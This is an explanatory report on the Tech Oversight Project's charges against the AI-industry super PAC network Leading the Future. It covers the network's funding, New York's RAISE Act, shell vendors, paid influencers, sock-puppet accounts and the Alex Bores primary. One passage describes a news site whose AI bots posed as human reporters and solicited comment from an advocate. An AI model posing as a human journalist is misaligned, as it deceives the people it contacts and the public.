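# The Tech Oversight Project's campaign against the Leading the Future super PAC

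## Who are the Tech Oversight Project and Leading the Future, and what rules are they fighting over?

Leading the Future is a network of political committees and nonprofits that AI industry investors and executives set up in August 2025 to influence US elections. It backs candidates of both parties who want a single national set of AI rules, and opposes candidates who favour stricter rules. The Tech Oversight Project is a small nonprofit in Washington, D.C., that presses lawmakers to regulate large technology companies more tightly. Since 2025 it has attacked the network as an industry attempt to buy weak AI laws. Much of the dispute is over whether states may keep making their own AI laws, and over one such law in particular, New York's RAISE Act.

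### Super PACs and nonprofits

The network's lead committee is a super PAC. A political action committee, or PAC, raises money to elect or defeat candidates, and an ordinary PAC can give some of that money directly to candidates. A super PAC cannot give money to candidates or coordinate with their campaigns, according to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025). But it can raise and spend unlimited sums on its own advertising for or against a candidate. Campaign Legal Center, in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), traces the growth of such spending to the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in Citizens United v. FEC. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), so anyone can look up who funded them.

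Nonprofits work under looser rules. The network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, is a 501(c)(4), a tax category for advocacy groups, and does not have to name its donors. NOTUS (2026) reported that such a group can run an "issue ad" that names a candidate and criticises their record on AI. As long as the ad avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the group only has to report the total it raised, in a yearly tax filing. Critics call this kind of spending "dark money".

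### The launch and the Fairshake model

Leading the Future announced itself on 25 August 2025 with "more than $100 million in initial funding already committed", in the words of the press release, which survives in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). The release named these backers:

- Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm of Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, also known as a16z
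- Greg Brockman, president and co-founder of OpenAI, and his wife Anna
- Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir who now runs the investment firm 8VC
- Ron Conway, an early-stage investor and Democratic donor
- Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine

Two strategists run Leading the Future, one from each party. Zac Moffatt heads Targeted Victory, a digital firm that works for Republicans. Josh Vlasto was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York, both Democrats.

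In the release, Leading the Future promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation, enable China to gain global AI superiority", or keep AI's benefits from the public, and to oppose politicians who support such policies. The group also told the press that it accepts "sensible guardrails". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by May 2026 the group was describing its main goal more narrowly, as electing members of both parties who would support federal AI policy and so prevent a state-by-state approach.

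Leading the Future collects most of its network's money and passes some of it to Think Big, which spends in Democratic races, and American Mission, which spends in Republican ones. In mid-October 2026, a fourth super PAC, Building the Future, began advertising for candidates friendly to data centres, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page that tracks the network's filings.

The founders took this design from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) recounts that Fairshake put about $200 million into the 2024 elections, supporting friendly candidates in both parties, and that Congress then passed a major law on stablecoins (digital tokens whose value tracks a currency such as the dollar). Fairshake also spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and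 helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto sceptic, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (2025). Both candidates might have lost anyway, but other politicians could see the risk of opposing the industry.

Leading the Future also shares people with Fairshake. Andreessen Horowitz was among Fairshake's largest donors, and Vlasto has been a Fairshake spokesman since 2023. Moore (2025) reported in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* that Conway had given Fairshake $500,000 but broke with it in 2024, furious that it had bought $12 million of advertising for Brown's Republican opponent. A year later he rejoined the same investors, and in October 2025 he gave $500,000 to Think Big.

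### How much money the network has

The network's announced totals run far ahead of the contributions in its federal filings.

| Date | Announced by the network | In federal filings |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, 25 August 2025 | More than $100 million "committed" | $25.1 million received by that day |
| End of 2025 | $125 million raised, $70 million in cash | $50.8 million raised, $49.6 million in cash |
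| April 2026 | More than $140 million raised | About $76 million raised |

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists only four sources of contributions to the lead committee in 2025. Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million on 22 August, which the filing attributes equally to the firm's two founders. Greg and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each in September, and Perplexity gave $100,000. OpenAI itself is not on the list. In February 2026 Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million, which was all the committee raised in the first quarter, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*.

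Citation Needed lists no large gift after that one. The lead committee's total was about $75 million in June 2026, and the tracker still showed $75.1 million after Building the Future began advertising in mid-October. The tracker's figure of $80.8 million for the whole network is too high because it counts a $5 million transfer to Think Big twice. Counting that money once brings the total to about $76 million, and Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans gave roughly 99 percent of it.

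The amount the network had announced by April 2026 exceeds the amount it filed by more than $60 million. No public source itemises the difference, but some of it can be narrowed down.

Pledges are probably part of it. The August release described money that had been committed, most of which had not arrived. The announced total later rose from $125 million in January to "more than $140 million" in April. Unless the April figure was well over $140 million, that increase was smaller than the $25 million Andreessen Horowitz gave in between. The smaller increase would make sense if the network had already included some of the firm's second gift in its January total.

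Another part of the money is in groups that do not report to the FEC. NOTUS reported that the $125 million covered the nonprofits as well as the super PACs. The cash figures are a better guide because they exclude pledges. The network claimed to have $70 million in hand at the start of 2026, while Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) puts the total reported by its federal committees at $49.6 million. If both figures are right, Build American AI or state-level committees held about $20 million. Donors probably gave most of that directly. NOTUS reported that the super PAC transferred $5 million to Build American AI in 2025, but this conflicts with the super PAC's filing. The committee paid out $11.04 million in total and $10 million of that went to other political committees, which left too little for a $5 million transfer.

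So outsiders can trace a little over half of what the network says it has raised. The rest may be money already received, promises or both.

### The Tech Oversight Project

The watchdog is much smaller than the super PAC. It had revenue of about $910,000 in 2024 and assets of $266,000, according to Grantable's *The Tech Oversight Project*, which draws on tax filings. Andreessen Horowitz's first cheque to the super PAC was about 27 times the watchdog's 2024 revenue.

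The Tech Oversight Project aims to rein in "Big Tech" through laws on antitrust, online safety, privacy and AI, according to its *About Us* page. The page names Google, Apple, Meta and Amazon as the main offenders and lists the group's methods as research, rapid response and "aggressive media tactics". Because the group behaves like a campaign team, its statements are best read as those of an advocate.

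The most detailed account of the Tech Oversight Project's origins comes from InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that profiles advocacy groups and describes the project's child-safety proposals as "online censorship". The site dates the founding to January 2022, citing press coverage from that month. According to the site, executive director Sacha Haworth worked for the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, the party's campaign arm for the House of Representatives, and for House Majority PAC, a Democratic super PAC, and was later communications director for Kyrsten Sinema's 2018 Senate campaign. The project's press releases from March 2022 already list Haworth as executive director.

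According to InfluenceWatch, the Tech Oversight Project gets most of its support from two funders: the Economic Security Project's advocacy arm, led by Chris Hughes, who co-founded Facebook, and Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of Pierre Omidyar, who founded eBay. Omidyar Network's grant records list $150,000 for the group, approved on 1 December 2023. That is a substantial gift for a group of this size, but one grant doesn't show that Omidyar is its main funder. InfluenceWatch is the only source here for the Economic Security Project money. The Tech Oversight Project's own page calls the group "proudly supported by everyday people" and mentions no foundation. As a nonprofit, it does not have to name its donors, and neither does Build American AI.

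### One national rulebook or fifty

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Lawyers call this preemption, and Congress can use it to override state rules on a whole subject. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI both supported the idea. The Senate removed the ban after members of both parties objected, and a second attempt failed later that year. In December President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws.

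Supporters of a single national standard argue that a developer sells the same model everywhere and should not have to satisfy fifty legislatures. At the launch of Leading the Future, Moffatt and Vlasto warned that a "patchwork of regulation" would slow the country in its race with China. Steve Scalise, the Republican House majority leader, told CNBC that state laws are "hurting innovation" and that overriding them will be the foundation of any federal bill.

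The case for state laws starts from the fact that Congress has passed no general law on AI safety. New York and California are therefore in effect setting the national rules, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) observed. Preemption without a federal replacement would leave the most advanced models with hardly any binding rules. In a statement on the New York State Senate website, Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Senate, called it the kind of "reasonable, commonsense safeguard" that people expect from any company with a dangerous product.

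The two camps are closer in principle than their advertising suggests. Vlasto denies that Leading the Future opposes state laws as such. Brad Carson, who leads the rival network Public First, told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Congress produced a "comprehensive federal approach". Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs his party's House commission on AI, said the objection was to "preempting with nothing". The camps disagree over what the federal law would require. Leading the Future's phrase "national regulatory framework" could describe a demanding statute or a nearly empty one. Critics have some reason to suspect the second, because two of its backers' firms had favoured the ten-year ban, which would have blocked state rules without setting any safety rules in their place.

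### What the RAISE Act requires

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in June 2025. Gounardes sponsored it in the Senate and Alex Bores in the Assembly. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered only "large developers", meaning companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing power for such training. A frontier model was one that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million of computing to train, or a smaller model trained from such a model's outputs at a cost above $5 million.

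Before releasing a frontier model, the developer had to write a safety plan, publish it with sensitive parts removed, and send it to the state. It also had to record its safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The bill forbade release if the model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused either by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

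Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" in her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the original text on 19 December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The agreed changes became a separate bill, which she signed on 27 March 2026. According to the New York State Senate's text, that bill repeals the original provisions and replaces them with new ones.

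| | As passed in June 2025 | As amended, in force from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have a safety plan | Developers with over $100 million in training costs | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Harm in question | 100 or more dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident |
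| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | No ban; the developer must follow its own published plan |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

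The most important change is the loss of the ban, which would have let the state go to court over a release that was too dangerous, even if the company's paperwork was in order. The amended law instead holds a company liable for hiding its safety plan, breaking it or misleading the public about it. It also narrows the duty to report incidents. The original version covered the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) whenever the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm, while the amended law covers it only if the theft leads to death, injury or a catastrophe. A heavily funded laboratory with little revenue, which the original version would have covered, no longer needs a safety plan.

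Some changes made the law stricter. Smaller frontier developers must now report incidents too, although only large developers can be fined for failing to do so. Large developers must also send the new office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and the office can write further rules. City & State (2025) described the result as essentially California's law with a handful of stronger provisions, which somewhat weakens the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, at least for those two states. The amended law also lets the office accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal standard, if one is ever created.

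Vlasto told CNBC that Leading the Future supports this final version. The network still spent about $8 million against Bores, largely because he had pushed for the stronger version.

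## What did the Tech Oversight Project accuse the super PAC of, and do the charges hold up?

On 17 November 2025, when Leading the Future's plan to target Bores became news, The Tech Oversight Project (2025) put out a press release welcoming the attack. Haworth called it "a badge of honor" and proof that New Yorkers could trust Bores to put the public ahead of "Big Tech billionaires". The group's *News & Updates* page lists no release about the super PAC between 10 September and that day.

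More statements followed in 2026:

- On 15 April, as new campaign finance filings came out, The Tech Oversight Project (2026) said that the network's "sole mission" was preemption and that it was hiding the names of its consultants.
- On 4 May, the group attacked Build American AI for paying social media influencers to promote its message.
- In June, it accused OpenAI of "outright lies" about its part in creating the super PAC.
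- Also in June, its newsletter accused the network of funding fake accounts that posted calls for violence.

The November release was careless with facts. It dated the super PAC's launch to September, but the launch was on 25 August. It presented the RAISE Act as protection against "dangerous AI chatbots, which are already claiming young people's lives", although it correctly gave the bill's threshold as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that drove one teenager to suicide would fall far below that. New York lawmakers dealt with chatbots and children in a different bill, which Bores also sponsored and which passed both houses in June 2026, according to The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*. The release also said that Fairshake had spent "hundreds of millions" on negative ads against Democrats.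 Fairshake spent about $200 million on its whole 2024 campaign, and part of that supported candidates, including Democrats.

### Blocking AI rules

The watchdog's most basic charge is that Leading the Future exists to stop AI regulation. Moffatt and Vlasto say they want a national framework with "sensible guardrails".

In its first months, the network campaigned much harder for a national approach than for the guardrails. Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super-PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations* reported that Build American AI began a $10 million advertising campaign for a "uniform national approach" in November 2025. Republicans in Congress were then trying to revive the ban on state AI laws. An early ad against Bores warned that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation" (WYSU, 2026). *Leading the Future stumbles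 as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) lists preemption without an equivalent federal standard among the positions the network backed.

The network's position softened in the spring of 2026. It endorsed the RAISE Act, and Build American AI endorsed SB 315, an AI safety bill in Illinois, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. These are the most concrete rules the network has supported. But the endorsements conceded little, because New York had already weakened the RAISE Act and the Illinois bill had already passed when Build American AI backed it.

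Both are also state laws. OpenAI has suggested that they could serve as a model for a federal one, which its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, calls "reverse federalism". Endorsing them doesn't commit Leading the Future to a federal bill with the same duties, and its largest donor, Andreessen Horowitz, may not want one. Another group the firm backs, the American Innovators Network, opposed both laws.

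Haworth was therefore right that preemption was the network's main cause, and right to doubt how much regulation it would accept in return. But calling preemption its "sole mission" goes too far, because the group later endorsed two state safety laws. Hashim and Irwin reported that in the autumn it also spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Haworth also exaggerated public opposition to preemption, calling it "universally hated" and then citing a two-to-one majority for letting states pass their own AI laws.

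### Attacking Democrats

In November the watchdog said that Leading the Future had launched "with the explicit goal of attacking Democrats" who pursue AI safety laws. That is wrong, because the network planned from the start to back candidates of both parties. Gizmodo noted that the bipartisan approach annoyed the White House. By April 2026 the watchdog was urging five House Democrats to disavow the network's endorsement.

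The network's spending was also bipartisan. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile hostile to Lehane, counted more than $15 million in 10 Democratic House races and more than $8 million in 18 Republican House and Senate races by early July. Over $8 million of the Democratic total was spent opposing Bores. Excluding his race, the network spent similar amounts on each party's races.

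The super PAC adapted its ads to each electorate. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes a Think Big ad that praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA", and a Texas ad that praised Chris Gober, a Republican, as a "MAGA warrior". Neither message is about AI. The ads suggest that the group will use whatever message wins a primary. It is fair to criticise its candour for this, but that is a different charge from partisanship.

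The charge does have a basis in the Bores race, where the network targeted a Democrat and spent far more than in any other race. The network's largest donors also have ties to President Trump. Brockman also gave $25 million to Trump's super PAC, according to Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry. Hashim and Irwin argue that the network courted donors from both parties and then alienated some of them with partisan moves. In October 2026, an aide to Ron Conway, the Democratic donor who had given to Think Big, said Conway regretted giving money to the operation.

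### Acting for OpenAI

In a June statement, the Tech Oversight Project called OpenAI and Leading the Future "two sides of the same coin". It based this claim on Brockman's money and Lehane's part in setting up the super PAC.

The Tech Oversight Project said that Greg and Anna Brockman had given $25 million, about a third of the $75 million raised. That matches the filings, and the share has hardly changed since. Leading the Future had said that the couple would give $50 million in total, with the second half due in early 2026, but they never gave the second half. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told OpenAI staff on Slack in June that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time". The change was not public until The New York Times reported it on 30 September. If the network counted the unpaid half in its announced totals, that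 would explain $25 million of the gap between those totals and the filings.

The Brockmans gave a third of the money, which doesn't amount to control. Andreessen Horowitz gave twice as much as they did, so if donors set the network's policy, the firm should have had more influence.

Lehane's role is less clear. The watchdog calls Leading the Future the "brainchild" of Lehane, but news reports describe a smaller part. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Obsolete, reported that Lehane took part in the first conversations about the project, along with Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs. WIRED reported that Lehane "helped set up" the super PAC. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, reported that Lehane also advised on creating Build American AI, and that people in AI policy circles think Lehane picked Vlasto to co-lead the network. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the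 Future denied this when Transformer asked, but that is weak evidence that it is true.

OpenAI denies any link as a company. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, posted on 1 June 2026, it said that it had made no donations to any super PAC, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that it neither directed Leading the Future nor had "visibility into their operations". Lehane had already told reporters "That's not OpenAI", as quoted by the watchdog, and told WIRED that the super PAC should "be their own independent outside thing". An OpenAI spokesperson later said that people setting up the super PAC had consulted Lehane, but that he had no current involvement.

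Some OpenAI employees also rejected the connection. Joshua Achiam, once the company's chief futurist, wrote that he knew of no relationship OpenAI had "as a company" with Bores, though he did not expect critics to find the distinction meaningful. Roon, a well-known pseudonymous employee, said the super PAC and OpenAI's policy team held "entirely opposite views on certain issues".

The strongest evidence against OpenAI's account came from inside the network. On 3 May, Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, texted Transformer that four entities funded the project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". Leamer later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say", although they dealt directly with Moffatt and Vlasto. Jesse Hunt, a spokesperson for Leading the Future, replied that no part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made its decisions.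 OpenAI said neither it nor the Brockmans had given to Build American AI.

Outsiders cannot resolve the conflict between these accounts because Build American AI does not publish its donors. Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. That would fit the super PAC's filings, which show money from Brockman and none from the company. It would also mean that a senior figure in the network saw little difference between Brockman and OpenAI.

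Brockman also made the donations seem less than purely private by telling WIRED in February that they served OpenAI's mission. In the June Slack message, Brockman wrote of "thinking hard about how to turn the ship on it", according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). That may mean Brockman hoped to change the super PAC's course, or only to limit the damage to OpenAI.

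Congressional staff often assume the network speaks for OpenAI, whatever its formal status. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. That reputation can help a company that wants influence without responsibility, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI directs the network.

OpenAI and the super PAC have also diverged in some ways. OpenAI employees pressed Lehane about the super PAC at a tense meeting in May, and in July a group of them said they would give more than $200,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC. Yildirim reported that by September OpenAI was backing two federal bills that would require independent audits of AI laboratories. On state laws, however, Build American AI endorsed SB 315 shortly after OpenAI did. Transformer noted that the two shifts matched closely,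 but also that OpenAI was not the network's only influence.

The evidence suggests that two of OpenAI's most senior executives helped create Leading the Future and that one of them provided a third of its funding. Nobody has shown that OpenAI itself funded or directed it, so the watchdog's phrase "outright lies" is too strong. A fairer criticism is that OpenAI's June post named Brockman but left out Lehane.

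### Hiding vendors and sponsors

Some of the watchdog's charges of concealment are about money that the network's super PACs paid to little-known companies, which may have hidden the firms that did the work. The others are about messages that reached the public without the network's name on them.

In April, the Tech Oversight Project said Leading the Future was hiding its communications and strategy consultants by paying them through Prusik Partners LLC. Tech Oversight gave no amounts and named no consultants, so the claim is hard to test.

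Campaign Legal Center made a more detailed case about the network's two main affiliates, Think Big and American Mission. Its FEC complaint of 5 May 2026, summarised in *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, alleged that each had sent nearly all its spending through a single shell company. The two shell companies were formed on the same day, a few weeks before the ads began. Both are Delaware companies that give mail centres as their official addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

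The sums grew after the complaint. In late October, The Intercept reported that more than $30 million had gone through the two companies. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) gives the figures for each company.

| Super PAC | Company it paid | In the May complaint | By late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Lantern Production Consultants | Over $6.4 million (96.8% of spending) | $21.3 million |
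| American Mission | Summit Ridge Media Group | Over $4.1 million (94.4% of spending) | $17.4 million |

The payments are not in dispute, because the super PACs reported them. The legal question is who did the work. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* explains that a committee may hire a company that hires others, but may not use a shell company to hide the firms it is really paying. The super PACs reported buying ad production, media placement and consulting from the same two new companies. Campaign Legal Center says that more established firms "almost certainly" did that work. It suspects that those firms wanted to avoid publicity, or feared that politicians would punish them for working with both parties.

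That inference is reasonable, but nobody has publicly identified the firms. Leading the Future told WIRED that its tactics are legal, and it did not answer The Intercept's request for comment. The FEC has too few members to act on the complaint, so the allegation remains unproven. The word "concealment" may also overstate what the arrangement does, since it obscures who made the ads but the super PACs still have to report who paid for them.

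The influencer campaign hid its sponsor from the audience. WIRED published the story in May after a marketing agency, SM4, offered WIRED reporter Taylor Lorenz a place in the campaign. Agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat, according to excerpts from the story in The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026). Build American AI supplied sample lines written as personal discoveries, including one that began "I just learned that China is trying really hard". The group had started with left-leaning women who post about family and lifestyle, and wanted to move on to political commentators and men.

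The watchdog called these "undisclosed influencer ads", which is slightly inaccurate. The two influencers Lorenz named had labelled their posts as advertising but didn't say who was paying, which matters more in politics than in product advertising. Transformer noted that the agency told Lorenz it reported directly to Vlasto. If so, the network's leadership was close to the campaign.

In its May statement, the Tech Oversight Project also said that Leading the Future "was behind a fake news site". The site, The Wire by Acutus, came to light when a bot posing as a reporter named Michael Chen emailed Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that supports the RAISE Act, to ask for comment on a Tennessee AI bill. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston, who works for the Midas Project, an AI industry watchdog, traced the site's links to Targeted Victory, Moffatt's firm. Johnston wrote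 only that the super PAC "appears to be funding it". Landymore, in Futurism, called the site's links to OpenAI circumstantial.

Leading the Future said it had never heard of the site before the article. It said a vendor had apparently used the site without the network's knowledge, and that it had stopped working with the vendor. Even by that account, a contractor for the network had used a site whose bots posed as journalists. But the Tech Oversight Project went further than the evidence when it said the network was behind the site.

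The allegation about sock puppets (fake accounts that hide who runs them) is the best supported. Lorenz and Johnston connected Build American AI to two X accounts posing as opponents. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who worry about AI, and "John Doomer" pretended to be one. According to the watchdog, the content included memes that ridiculed the industry's critics with pictures of people with Down syndrome. Two weeks before an attack on OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's property, "John Doomer" responded to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". Another post was a boast about mailing dryer lint to technology companies to sabotage the cooling systems of data centres.

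Transformer reported that Build American AI had admitted that one of its vendors was behind several such accounts. The admission came within days of OpenAI's June post condemning "astroturfing", or disguising a paid campaign as a spontaneous public movement.

The Tech Oversight Project said in a newsletter headline that Leading the Future was "funding false-flag calls for violence". "False flag" is fair, since a vendor for a pro-AI group was posing as an extreme opponent of AI. But the posts quoted by Obsolete do not have to be read as "calls for violence". The rifle image is menacing, but it is not a call to attack a particular person. The watchdog also said that Vlasto and the OpenAI executive Jason Kwon had helped spread the accounts' content, which would show that they had seen it but not that they knew who was behind it. Build American AI's admission does not make clear whether anyone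 at the network approved the posts.

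## What happened when Leading the Future tried to keep Alex Bores out of Congress?

Alex Bores represents part of Manhattan's East Side in the New York State Assembly. He has a master's degree in computer science and worked in the technology industry for years before winning his seat in 2022. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary in New York's 12th Congressional District (NY-12), in the middle of Manhattan, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. The district is so heavily Democratic that the winner of the primary on 23 June 2026 would in effect be Nadler's successor.

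### The network's first target

Leading the Future announced on 17 November 2025 that it would oppose Bores. Moffatt and Vlasto said Bores had pushed "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country in AI, according to a CNBC story carried in Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot*. They called the RAISE Act an example of the "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China win the race for AI leadership. Hochul had not yet signed the bill, so the attack also showed other politicians what might happen to them if they supported it.

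Bores replied that if the industry was scared of regulators who understood its business, it was "telling on themselves". The same morning, he asked for donations on X to fight back against "Trump mega-donors". Bores (2026) recalled in *The Nation* that the super PAC at first promised to spend "millions" against him and three weeks later raised the figure to at least $10 million. It eventually spent about $8 million.

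Bores then put AI at the centre of his campaign. He published a plan for Congress that included independent safety tests for powerful models, a national privacy law and an "AI dividend" paid for by taxing large AI companies, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan*.

### The Palantir advertisements

Bores expected the network to avoid AI in its ads because polls showed that the public wanted safety rules. "I'm sure they won't come after me on AI," he told Politico (2026). One early ad did attack the RAISE Act, but the ads that drew the most attention were about immigration.

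Bores worked from 2014 to 2019 at Palantir, a data company whose customers include Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which carries out deportations. In January 2026 Think Big, the network's super PAC for Democratic races, released an ad saying he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE". Wright, writing for CNN, quoted its closing lines, "ICE is powered by Bores' tech. Manhattan is smarter than that". Federal agents had just killed two people in Minneapolis, and most of the Democratic candidates wanted to abolish ICE. City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) reported that the group had already spent $326,000 on the ad, compared with about $120,000 on its first one in December. Axios later put the cost of the January ad at $1 million.

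Bores's campaign wrote to Think Big and the television stations to demand that they stop running the ad, which it called "false and defamatory". Palantir held an ICE contract while Bores worked there, but he says he never worked on it. His projects were for other agencies, including the Department of Justice. His campaign says that he refused a request to add immigration work to the Justice Department contract, and that a patent in his name covers software for reading banks' loan records. No published evidence contradicts this. The ad's claim is therefore true only if any senior job at Palantir counts as work for ICE.

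Bores's account of why he left Palantir is harder to check. He said in 2022 that he quit when the company decided to renew its ICE contract without safeguards he had recommended. City & State's *Alex Bores' work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance* (2026) reports that he left in March 2019, after finding another job, and that ICE renewed the contract that August. His campaign says he had expected the renewal. By then critics had been objecting to the contract publicly for two years, and the only details Bores gave of his own objections were that he had talked with colleagues. The dates fit his story, but the evidence for his motive is mostly his own word.

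Critics called the ad hypocritical because Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder and Trump supporter, was one of the network's founding backers. Vlasto answered that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the network's Republican arm, and not to Think Big. The lead committee's 2025 filing is consistent with this, as it shows no contribution from Lonsdale. But American Mission and Think Big belong to the same operation, and its largest donors also included supporters of Trump, whose deportation campaign the ad condemned.

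Vlasto in turn accused Bores of hypocrisy, saying Bores had spent years "working inside the very systems he attacks", and demanded a full account of his work and pay at Palantir. That is a reasonable demand to make of a candidate who campaigns against ICE, but concern about his Palantir work is less convincing as the network's real motive, because its November announcement was entirely about AI laws. Five current and former Palantir employees made a similar point in Fast Company's *A Palantir cofounder is backing a group attacking Alex Bores*. They called the campaign opportunistic, and several saw it as more a fight within the technology industry than one about immigration.

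### Money on Bores's side

The attack brought in donors who wanted stricter AI rules. The main group was Public First, the rival network led by Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma. It consists of a nonprofit, Public First Action, and three affiliated super PACs. By June the network had spent roughly $12 million supporting Bores, according to NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI*. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million and set up a separate super PAC, You Can Push Back. Larsen told Newsday that the decision "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates".

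Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude and competes with OpenAI, gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. News outlets widely assumed the money would pay for election ads. In April, Transformer reported in *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* that Anthropic had barred the nonprofit from using the money to influence federal elections. The company disclosed this only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Transformer argued that the earlier silence had helped Public First, because politicians and other donors believed the group had more money for elections than it did.

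Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, after the primary, and said that neither gift could be used to influence any candidate's election at any level (Anthropic, 2026). The money can still pay for ads on AI policy, some of which come close to campaigning. Public First Action ran one with the line "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer".

The restricted money may also have helped indirectly. A nonprofit of this type cannot make election work its main activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that election work must stay below half of its total spending. If Public First Action spends $20 million of Anthropic's money on public education, it can spend almost $20 million of other donors' money on elections within that limit. Carson told Newsday that the group had raised $30 million from other organisations before Anthropic gave anything.

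Vlasto was not quite right to say that Anthropic, its investors and the groups it funds had spent millions to elect Bores. Larsen is an investor and Anthropic funds Public First, but nobody has shown that the company's own money paid for the ads. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the Public First network $1 million. That was a personal gift, like the Brockmans' far larger gift of $25 million to Leading the Future.

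The support also gave Bores's opponents a way to attack him. Jack Schlossberg, a rival candidate and President Kennedy's grandson, told him at a debate that he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Bores answered that the fight was between two ideologies, not two companies, and that teachers and progressive activists were also on his side.

Some of the help was covert. After Schlossberg complained of fake accounts working for Bores, Politico found at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts posting in Bores's favour. It also found evidence of a possible link to Larsen's super PAC, which declined to comment, according to The Verge Today. If the link is real, both sides in the AI fight used undisclosed social media campaigns.

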